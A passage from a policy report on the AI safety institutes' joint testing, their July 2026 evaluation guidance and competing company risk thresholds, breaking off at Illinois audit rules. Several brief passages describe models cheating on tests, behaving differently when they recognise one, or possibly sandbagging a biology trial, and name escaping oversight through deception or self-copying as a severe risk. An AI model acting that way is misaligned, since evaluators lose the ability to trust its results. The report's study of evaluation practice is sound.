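Using the same settings in every test would not solve the problem either, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another and can make the comparison unfair. After the third exercise, the members suggested trying out settings on a few typical tasks before each full test. This makes the test fairer to each model, but one institute may put more effort into these trials than another, which was also the problem in the reading test.

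### Who ran the models

The exercises were joint, but the members did different work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded the role of each institute in each exercise. This gave them 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third. The totals are as follows:

| Institute | Exercises with a documented role | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
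|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's part grew from assessing Kiswahili responses in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks, with their tools, for the third. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way does not enable an institute to evaluate models independently. They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

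National wealth does not fully explain the pattern, since Canada's role was much like Kenya's. Canada may have chosen to specialise in languages, and the public records don't show whether either country wanted to do more. Reports also tend to describe the leaders' work most fully, so an institute with no documented role may still have contributed.

Dividing the work can save effort, as when five other authorities were able to build on the French authority's analysis of Google's privacy policy for the Working Party. But those authorities then had to investigate under their own laws, which gave them a reason to check the analysis. An institute that has never run a common test has not had a similar chance to learn whether the instructions work on its own equipment. Kenya may lack the computing power to run one, because Adan and colleagues found a permanent team and a long-term mandate there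 but no public record of dedicated computers.

The division also affects quality. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the network, and Kenya, which knew Kiswahili best, did not control the scoring.

The American role shrank from one exercise to the next. The United States co-led the first, is recorded only as commenting on the cybersecurity analysis in the second, and did not take part in the third. It still had some influence there, because the other institutes used the American center's version of Cybench. It had much more influence on the network's written guidance.

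### Eight points of agreement

The American center hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss what good automated testing looks like. On 30 January 2026 it released its own draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Two weeks later, the network published the results of the San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points on which the members agreed:

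1. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start.
2. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
3. They should adjust the model and the settings to the purpose, whether that is the model's best performance or its everyday performance.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
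6. They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
7. They should state how uncertain the results are and design tests that reflect real use.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures.

Hardly anyone would object to these points, but several address problems from the exercises. The third deals with the gap on the reading test, and the fourth with faults like the misnamed file. None includes a number or a procedure, so an institute could accept all eight without changing much.

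The members also listed five unsettled questions. They disagreed about how flexible a template for reports should be. They also left open whether a test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, what evaluators should do first when resources are short, what they should keep secret, and how to test a complete AI product rather than the model inside it.

Individual institutes have since proposed answers to three of these questions. AISI reports that the French institute advises evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and to begin with small tests that show whether a larger one is worthwhile. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that testers should examine applications as well as the models they are built on, because people use the applications. Canada's answer concerns secrecy. The other members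 have not adopted these answers as common positions.

### From an objective to a debugged result

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance, *Best Practice*, at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. It covers existing automated tests and takes the evaluator through them in order.

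The evaluator first writes down the objective, because comparing two models for a customer requires different tests from finding out whether one of them could help a hacker.

The next step is to define the *construct*, the specific ability the test should measure. If the construct is knowledge of university chemistry but half the questions in a benchmark require long calculations, a model may fail them because it is bad at arithmetic. The evaluator should measure the two skills separately or choose another benchmark. They should also check that the benchmark is hard enough to distinguish between good models and that the models are unlikely to have seen the questions in training.

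The evaluator then designs the test. Here the members found a partial answer to the problem from the first exercise. The scoring should always be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

Adjusting the prompts and settings in this way is part of *elicitation*. The main danger is that the evaluator refines a prompt until it suits the particular questions, which inflates the score. To prevent this, the members recommend dividing the benchmark into three parts. The evaluator tries out ideas on two to five questions, refines the prompt on 70–80% of the benchmark, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final test. The evaluator should not look at the final questions until the refining is finished, and should record every change and the reason for it.

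During the test, the evaluator logs everything the model received and produced, and how any automated judge scored the output. The logs should identify the version of the model, the company that hosted it, the version of the test code and all the settings. With such records, the American and Singaporean teams of 2024 could have found the cause of their different maths scores sooner. The evaluator should also start with a small run, so that a mistake does not waste the whole budget.

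Debugging continues throughout. The members warn that a model may cheat, for example by looking up the answers online, or may behave differently because it recognises a test. The host may also be running a weakened version of the model. They recommend that evaluators read transcripts and compare early results with published scores. They also recommend checking any automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample, a need shown by the second and third exercises.

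The guidance makes differences between institutes easier to explain, but it will not always remove them. It sets no minimum effort for elicitation, so one evaluator could try five prompts and another 500, and both could be following the guidance.

### How much fifty questions can show

The advice on dividing a benchmark has a cost in precision. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. Keeping 20–30% of them for the final test leaves 40–60. If a model answers half of 50 final questions correctly, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

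1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

The result is therefore 50%, give or take 14 percentage points. The model's true success rate on other questions of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so using all 200 questions in the final test would reduce it to about 7 points.

Having few questions is a bigger problem when two institutes compare results. If each tests a model on its own 50 questions and both models score around 50%, a gap of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance. The institutes could reduce this noise by using the same final questions, but they would then have to share them securely. Repeating each question several times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but does not make up for having few questions.

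The members recognise part of this. They describe the percentages as a rule of thumb, advise evaluators to report margins of error, and note that the absolute size of the set used for refining prompts is usually what matters. An evaluator with 200 questions could refine the prompt on 40 and keep 160, which would reduce the margin of error to about 8 points. NIST has also published a report on the statistics of benchmark scores, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

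### The American draft behind the text

The network's guidance builds on the American draft, NIST AI 800-2, and repeatedly refers readers to it for details. Its two main parts, on choosing evaluations and on running them, match the first two parts of the draft. The members renamed the draft's "performance optimisation" as "capability elicitation". They also added material, including the British method of dividing a benchmark into three and advice from a Singaporean handbook.

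Starting from an existing draft saved time, as it did when the medical device regulators adopted principles that three of them had already written. It also gave the American center a large influence over the result. The guidance links to the initial public draft, so a later American revision could make the two texts inconsistent.

Researchers at Princeton University criticized the draft, telling NIST that accuracy is a necessary but not sufficient objective and asking it to give reliability more weight. The third exercise supports their view. A model that always solves the same half of the problems gets the same average score as one that solves every problem half the time, and inconsistent results on the same problem were common on Intercode.

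The American draft has a third part, on analysing and reporting results. The network's guidance has no equivalent part and explicitly leaves out how to interpret results.

### What the guidance leaves out

The network's members also excluded several kinds of evaluation:

- tests of agents, although much of the advice applies to them too
- tests of safeguards, in which the tester tries to get past a model's refusals
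- tests of propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than with, for example, an internet search
- assessments by specialists of whether a model can do professional work
- open-world evaluations, a field that is still emerging.

The second exercise was largely about safeguards and the third was about agents, so the guidance applies most directly to the kind of test the institutes ran in 2024. Starting there was sensible, because question-and-answer tests need few resources and new evaluators will probably run them first. But the omissions matter when evaluators test for dangerous capabilities. A model may answer most questions about viruses correctly without being able to help a novice in a laboratory, and an uplift study would measure that help more directly.

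The institutes agreed more easily because they left out interpretation. Two governments can follow the same steps, both get 50%, and still disagree about whether that is alarming.

### Seven months and two doublings

The members finished the text about seven months after the San Diego meeting, which was fast for a network of regulators. The Working Party took six months just to finalise its draft guidelines on high-risk processing, and its opinion on purpose limitation took about three years from work programme to publication.

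AI progress is faster still. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the research organisation METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, it almost quadruples in seven months. If the best model could complete a two-hour task when the members met, its successor could complete one of nearly eight hours by the time they had finished writing.

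METR's estimate is mostly about software tasks, and some of the guidance will go out of date faster than the rest. Evaluators will still need to keep their final questions separate when models are much stronger, but specific findings go out of date sooner. For example, doubling the token limit hardly helped in the third exercise, but the guidance now cites later British work showing that higher limits do raise success rates on cybersecurity tasks.

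The delay is most serious for agents. The members tested agents together in July 2025, left them out of the guidance a year later and plan to give them particular attention in the next texts. If a text on agents takes another seven months from the Seoul meeting, it will appear in early 2027. At METR's rate, the length of tasks agents can complete would by then have doubled about five times since the July 2025 exercise, on which the members could base the text.

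### Use since July

The clearest signs that the guidance is being used come from members. The Australian government published it domestically in July, and the Canadian institute has drawn on it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, cites it alongside NIST AI 800-2 as a source of best practice on disclosing results.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has also used findings from these exercises. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the joint testing led by Singapore in explaining how safeguards can weaken outside English. The citation does not show that the Forum has adopted the institutes' method.

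Publishing or citing guidance is also easier than following it, and there is little public evidence that any institute has tested a model according to the network's guidance. Good evidence would be a test report in which the evaluator states the objective, shows how they divided the questions and explains any departure from the common steps. Medical device regulators report every year on which of their documents they have implemented, but the network's guidance does not call for its members to do the same.

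## The attempt to define dangerous capabilities in common

The network's guidance does not specify which test results should worry a government. At the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024, before the network existed, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on this question by developing shared risk thresholds for the most advanced models.

The signatories listed in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* include all ten members of the institute network. They named two kinds of capability that could pose "severe risks". One was meaningful help for terrorists and other non-state groups in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. The signatories aimed to have proposals ready to discuss at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China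 joined the discussions in Seoul but did not sign.

Sixteen AI companies had made a similar promise the day before, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also agreed to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate".

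Some of the companies have at least written thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 20 companies that had signed by December 2025. Twelve of them had published a safety policy, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds.

### What governments have produced since Seoul

At the Paris summit, the British institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, held a workshop on risk thresholds. Experts from AI companies and the EU's AI Office met representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports what they discussed. It proposes no threshold and ends with open questions, such as how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. Governments had hoped to have proposals on much the same questions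 by then.

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which combined an expert survey with a public consultation, found agreement on at least some principles. Participants generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes and thought that neither companies nor governments should set them alone.

The next summit took place in India in February 2026. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international limits on AI, had hoped states would use the summit to endorse a first set of limits based on the Seoul commitments. The campaign's account of its progress mentions a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but no endorsement.

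*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, takes a more optimistic view of the period since then. It argues that the major powers now worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that people cannot control. In May 2026, for example, the US Treasury Secretary said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

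A shared list of dangers is useful, but governments already had the beginnings of one in Seoul. They had promised to agree on the level at which a dangerous capability becomes unacceptable. More than two years later, researchers comparing thresholds for particular capabilities still had to rely on those that companies had written for themselves.

### Compute, capability and risk

Part of the difficulty is that "threshold" can refer to three different quantities.

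A *compute threshold* is an amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. GCSP sees a rough consensus forming around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, based on texts from South Korea, China and the US Congress. The consensus is weaker than those texts suggest, because the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a lower threshold and presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP.

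Evaluations measure whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*. A *risk threshold* limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. The American aviation regulator sets a precise one, requiring that failures which would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight.

Participants at the Paris workshop warned that it is hard to translate one type into another. Similarly, a bigger engine usually makes a car faster, and faster cars tend to be more dangerous, but nobody can work out the number of deaths from the size of the engine.

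With AI, the first conversion fails because companies keep getting more out of the same amount of computation. The result also depends on how much computing power the model can use during the test. In a simulated attack on a company's network, models got up to 59% further when testers raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million.

The second conversion fails because risk depends on people as well as on the model. A model that can break into a power station's computers has the same capability whether ten vetted researchers use it or anyone can download it, but the risk is much higher if anyone can download it. The risk also depends on how many people would try to break in and how well the power station is defended.

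Companies often use two types of threshold in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The first, a capability threshold, marks when a model needs closer attention. The second, which is closer to a limit on risk, determines whether they can release the model once they have added safeguards.

### Three companies' thresholds for biological weapons

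Biological weapons should be relatively easy to agree on, since nearly every company with capability thresholds has one for these weapons and no government wants terrorists to have them. The table compares the current thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* with Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording, as quoted by METR.

| Threshold | Whose ability the model raises | Compared with what | Which weapons |
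|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | people with a basic technical background, such as a first degree in science | not stated | chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, upper | a well-funded team that includes people with recent PhDs | for example, the best AI models of 2023 | new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 |
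| OpenAI, lower | novices with a basic relevant technical background | the tools available in 2021 | known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, upper | experts, or the model itself when connected to laboratory equipment | not stated | highly dangerous new threats, and for the model itself also regulated biological agents |
| Google DeepMind | people with low to medium resources | no generative AI | chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that add expected harm "at severe scale" |

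Anthropic's lower threshold covers both making and using a weapon, while OpenAI's similar threshold covers only making one. Google DeepMind's threshold differs in type because it depends on the expected harm as well as on what the model can do. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has since added a "tracked" level for these weapons, meant to catch significant risks from less capable models.

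The definitions also change quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In April its upper threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic then acknowledged that many existing models already met this wording if it was read literally, and rewrote the threshold in May. The new version applies to a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

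### One test result and three verdicts

Suppose an institute gives 200 biology graduates a laboratory task that uses a harmless organism but requires the same skills as one step in producing a known biological weapon. Half of them may search the internet but not use AI, and 10 of these 100 complete the task. The other 100 may also use a new model, and 30 of them complete it.

The test closely matches OpenAI's lower threshold. The participants are novices with relevant training, the weapon is known, and the internet without AI is roughly what people had in 2021. Three times as many people succeeded with the model as without it, so the model has probably crossed the threshold. OpenAI also treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule this out.

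**Anthropic's lower threshold** is harder to apply. The participants have the right background, but nobody tested whether they could obtain the other materials, finish the weapon or use it, so the definition, read strictly, is not met. Anthropic would probably apply the safeguards anyway, as it did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without being certain that the model had reached the threshold. The test gives almost no information about the upper threshold, which concerns well-funded teams.

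Applying Google DeepMind's threshold requires figures that the test cannot supply. Assume that ten people a year would attempt such an attack, that one in 1,000 of those who complete this step would also complete the others, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The model then raises expected deaths from 10 a year (10 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 10,000) to 30, an increase of 20. If one in 100 would complete the other steps, the increase is 200. The policy doesn't quantify "severe scale", so evaluators could disagree about the verdict even if they agreed on all these assumptions.

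An institute that published this result would therefore leave each company to draw its own conclusion. Those conclusions also don't fully determine what companies do. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic judged a later model, Claude Mythos/Fable 5, to have reached only the lower threshold but added protections for both thresholds. That was cautious, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the thresholds.

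### A common floor for hacking

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn the three companies' thresholds into common minimum ones. Any company could still set stricter thresholds for itself. For misuse, they start from expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They estimate, for example, that criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords and take over accounts, that 10% succeed, and that each success costs $10,000. The losses total $80 billion a year, and a model that raised the success rate to 11% would add $8 billion.

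The method then adjusts the result for how widely the company releases the model. Public access through the company's own service counts as 1. Restricted access counts as less, and releasing the model for download can count as more, because people can then remove its safeguards. If limiting access to vetted customers cut the exposure to a tenth, the model in the example would add $0.8 billion. A company therefore gets credit for restricting access, but only if auditors can confirm that the restrictions work.

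Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year across ten kinds of attack. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on many of the researchers' own guesses and on a worldwide total for cybercrime that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help.

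The proposed threshold sensibly relies on a simpler test, the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model crosses the lowest threshold if it can complete the whole attack using at most 100 million tokens per attempt. No model released before 2026 had done so. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview later completed it in six of ten.

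Under this rule, both companies would have had to add safeguards. OpenAI did so under its own policy, after classing GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber capability. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so it required no safeguards, though the company could still choose to add them.

The proposed rule requires the lower end of the margin of error to be above zero, which the researchers intend to prevent a single lucky attempt from deciding the result. But with the method they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. Accepting a single success may be reasonable, but it does not provide the protection they describe. The number of attempts also matters a great deal, because a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%.

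### Why biology has no common floor yet

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons and concluded that nobody can yet set a defensible threshold. Researchers can compare their estimates of harm from cyberattacks with real losses, because criminals hack companies every day. But there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, and expert opinion cannot make up for the missing data.

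The chance of success is also harder to estimate, because an attacker has to get through several stages. Planning mostly requires information, which language models can provide. Other stages require physical materials and practical skills. Suppose a model raises the chance of successful planning from 50% to 100%, while the chance of completing the other stages stays at 1%. The overall chance doubles, from 0.5% to 1%, but the attacker still fails 99 times out of 100. Better planning alone would trigger a threshold set at any doubling. The researchers therefore want a future threshold to count only improvements at the practical stages, where they have the least evidence.

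The existing tests mostly cover the earlier stages. On one test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. Anthropic's trials come closer to measuring the whole process. Participants' plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

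This doesn't mean the risk is low. Automated laboratories and biological design software may make the practical stages easier, and if regulators wait for good data on those stages before setting a threshold, they could set it too late.

### A speed limit for AI research

The third proposal concerns models that speed up AI research itself. The companies' thresholds are easier to combine here because each refers to the pace of progress. Anthropic's April policy set the threshold at twice the normal rate over a year, while OpenAI's sets it at five times the 2024 rate over "several months". If that means three months, both add one extra year of progress. Doubling the normal rate for a year produces 24 months of progress in 12, and five times the normal rate for three months produces 15 months of progress in three. Google DeepMind's policy refers only to a substantial acceleration, which is compatible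 with either threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose the second version, which is measured by a combined score on many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before the release of Mythos Preview, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

The rate was, however, already above the doubling in Anthropic's own policy. This did not settle whether the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold, because the rate had not lasted a year and Anthropic also considers whether automated research is a plausible cause. But the case shows that a common minimum built from what every company already accepts can't be stricter than the most permissive company's threshold.

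### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Lawmakers have put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures, according to Anterola and colleagues.

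The EU took another approach in its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers four systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company that signs has to divide each risk into tiers based on what models can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the company's model has reached, but each company writes its own.

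California also leaves this step to companies, which must publish how they define and assess their own thresholds. Its law specifies a number of deaths but no level of capability. An official could apply the Working Party's nine criteria for high-risk data processing by counting how many were met. California's definition is much harder to apply because it depends on how many deaths a new model may cause, which nobody can count in advance.

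Other definitions use different thresholds. Britain's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would meet California's definition of a catastrophe but not the register's death threshold. The Frontier Model Forum refers to harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage, and acknowledges that developers have no standard definition.

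Companies have responded by separating their legal duties from their own policies. OpenAI uses thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in the document it wrote for regulators, but notes that its older *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) says that framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic has declined to use California's definition in its main policy, where "catastrophic" refers to harms such as threats to human existence. It deals with the law in a separate document. A legal definition can therefore be in force without changing the threshold a company uses for its own decisions.

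### Why governments have not agreed

The weakness of the science best explains the lack of a numerical threshold for biological weapons, where the evidence is too thin to support one. It is a less convincing explanation for hacking, because the British institute has already used the network simulation on successive models and a government could adopt the proposed threshold now. Participants at the Paris workshop also pointed out that people began to discuss thresholds for the nuclear industry when it was still new.

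Governments did not need better science to agree on what counts as severe harm. California, for example, set its thresholds at 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage without laboratory trials.

Secrecy limits what a common test for some weapons could contain. OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and only some of the institutes can exchange classified information with one another. Governments can still agree on a definition, since the companies have published theirs.

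Commercial interests probably matter more. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company changed this in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind also considers competitors, and may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available.

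That reasoning makes sense for a single release, but the effects accumulate. If each new model adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, every release looks minor, but ten releases raise the risk by 63%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline would prevent it, but could put a company that keeps to it at a disadvantage. Bank regulators had the same problem with capital standards, and it gives companies a reason to want common thresholds as well as to fear them. Anthropic calls on countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

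People disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and measurement cannot settle that. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic processes. It says these groups have replaced established safety methods with vague alternatives and tolerate too much risk, and justify this by citing an arms race and speculative threats to humanity's existence.

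The complaint about who decides is strong, because companies write their own thresholds even where the law requires them to have some. The preference for established methods is harder to apply to terrorism. An aviation regulator can check a failure rate against millions of flights, but there is no comparable record for biological attacks.

Commercial interests and disagreement over acceptable risk fit what governments have left undone better than the other explanations do. Governments could have defined severe harm, or adopted a provisional threshold for hacking, without solving the problems in biology. Either step would have forced them to say publicly how much danger they would accept, and to impose costs on companies that many of them want to attract.

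### The case for red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on prohibitions, which go further than extra safeguards. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories want an international agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

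The campaign gives examples of two kinds of red lines but does not endorse a particular list. Some would ban uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others would ban systems that can do certain things, such as copy themselves without permission or help people develop weapons of mass destruction.

The campaign mainly argues that rivals can agree on a few disasters they all want to avoid. The United States and the Soviet Union supported treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War. The Chemical Weapons Convention later set up a body of inspectors, which oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. The campaign suggests a similar technical body for AI and considers the institute network well placed to help.

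A recent case supports the claim that a common definition is urgent. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities under its own framework. This level covers models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to the July comparison by Anterola and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had an equivalent threshold. OpenAI therefore had to use its own definition to decide whether a model had reached one of the most dangerous levels anyone had described.

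The precedents are weaker for capabilities than for uses. Inspectors can count barrels of nerve agent, but they would have to judge whether a model "facilitates" the development of a weapon. In the example of the biology graduates, 20 more people out of 100 completed one step, and reasonable governments could disagree about whether that counts as facilitation. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons avoids this problem, and the American and Chinese presidents had already agreed on the principle in 2024.

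The 31 December deadline for an enforceable agreement was probably always too ambitious, and it now looks very unlikely to be met. The campaign reports that its workshops kept identifying the same six areas of concern and that it has engaged with diplomats from more than 20 countries, which is useful groundwork.

### The case against fixing thresholds early

A threshold tied to a particular test can become obsolete within a year. In the institutes' exercise of July 2025, the better model solved only about a tenth of the Cybench hacking problems. By the following summer the best models solved about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark because it could no longer distinguish between them. The institutes had not tested the strongest models of 2025, so the comparison exaggerates the speed of progress, but a treaty based on Cybench would still have needed amending within about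 a year.

An early definition can also focus attention on the wrong danger. Participants at the Paris workshop warned against groupthink and against holding every type of risk to the same standard when the evidence differs so much. If governments concentrate only on a few agreed thresholds, companies may neglect risks that fall just outside them, or train models to do well on the agreed tests without making them safer.

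These objections apply much more to the tests than to the definition of harm, since the meaning of 50 deaths will not change when the next model comes out. Governments could agree on how much harm counts as severe and who must show that a model is below the limit, while letting the institutes replace the tests as models improve. They would have to review the thresholds on fixed dates, because otherwise a company could always argue that the current test was out of date.

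Intermediate levels could reduce the harm from mistakes. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels that partial evidence would trigger, with criteria set before anyone sees the results. A model that tripled beginners' success at one laboratory step could then require some extra protection immediately, even if experts still disagreed about whether it could help anyone complete a weapon.

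## How the institutes' guidance could gain legal or commercial force

A common test changes what developers do only if somebody acts on the result. The Working Party's members could act through their own investigations and orders. Most of the institutes can't, so other bodies would have to attach consequences to their guidance. The EU's AI Office is in the best position to do so, but auditors, standards bodies, customers, insurers and heads of government could too. None of the main laws and agreements on advanced AI mentions the network's July 2026 guidance, so each of these bodies would have to choose to use it.

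### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Office belongs to the network and can fine developers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act doesn't specify those protocols, but the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail in Appendix 3 of its safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

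artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Article 55 of the Act applies to all four companies.

The network's guidance would help with some of the Code's requirements more than others:

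| What the Code requires | What the network's guidance offers |
|---|---|
| Internal validity: the score reflects the model's ability, not a fault in the test | steps for defining the ability, reading transcripts and debugging |
| External validity: the result holds outside the test | help with choosing a suitable benchmark |
| Reproducibility: somebody else can repeat the test | detailed logs of inputs, outputs, versions and settings |
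| Elicitation that is at least state of the art | a method for refining prompts, with no minimum effort |
| Independent outside evaluators | advice on how such evaluators should run automated tests |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the rule on elicitation requires a company's tests to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and to minimise the chance that the model hides what it can do. A tester who only asks the model plain questions has not met the rule if criminals could give it extra tools and retrain it.

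The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also summarises the rule on outside evaluators in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company does not need outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts. Otherwise it must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and a version with few of its safeguards.

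The network's guidance could probably gain force most easily through the phrase "state of the art". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A method that the AI Office has agreed on with nine other members is good evidence of the minimum a competent tester should do. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the Code's drafting also urged the Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply. The Office could therefore announce that it expects test reports to follow the network's steps or explain why they do not. Britain's ICO did something similar when it incorporated the Working Party's opinion on personal data into its own guidance.

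A developer that ignored such an announcement would not automatically break the law, but it would have to convince the Office that its own method was at least as good. If it failed, the Office could test the model itself, order changes or impose a fine. The drafters of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, so even an evaluation unit of 36 people could examine each company's methods.

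The Office should not treat the guidance as sufficient, though, and would probably need to draw on RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) as well. The network's guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) applies to existing automated tests and excludes advice on how to build new ones. RAND's paper covers some of what is missing, including studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and organises its advice around the same three qualities as the Code: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

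### What an auditor in Illinois would check

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Its law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Cooley (2026). Each such company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

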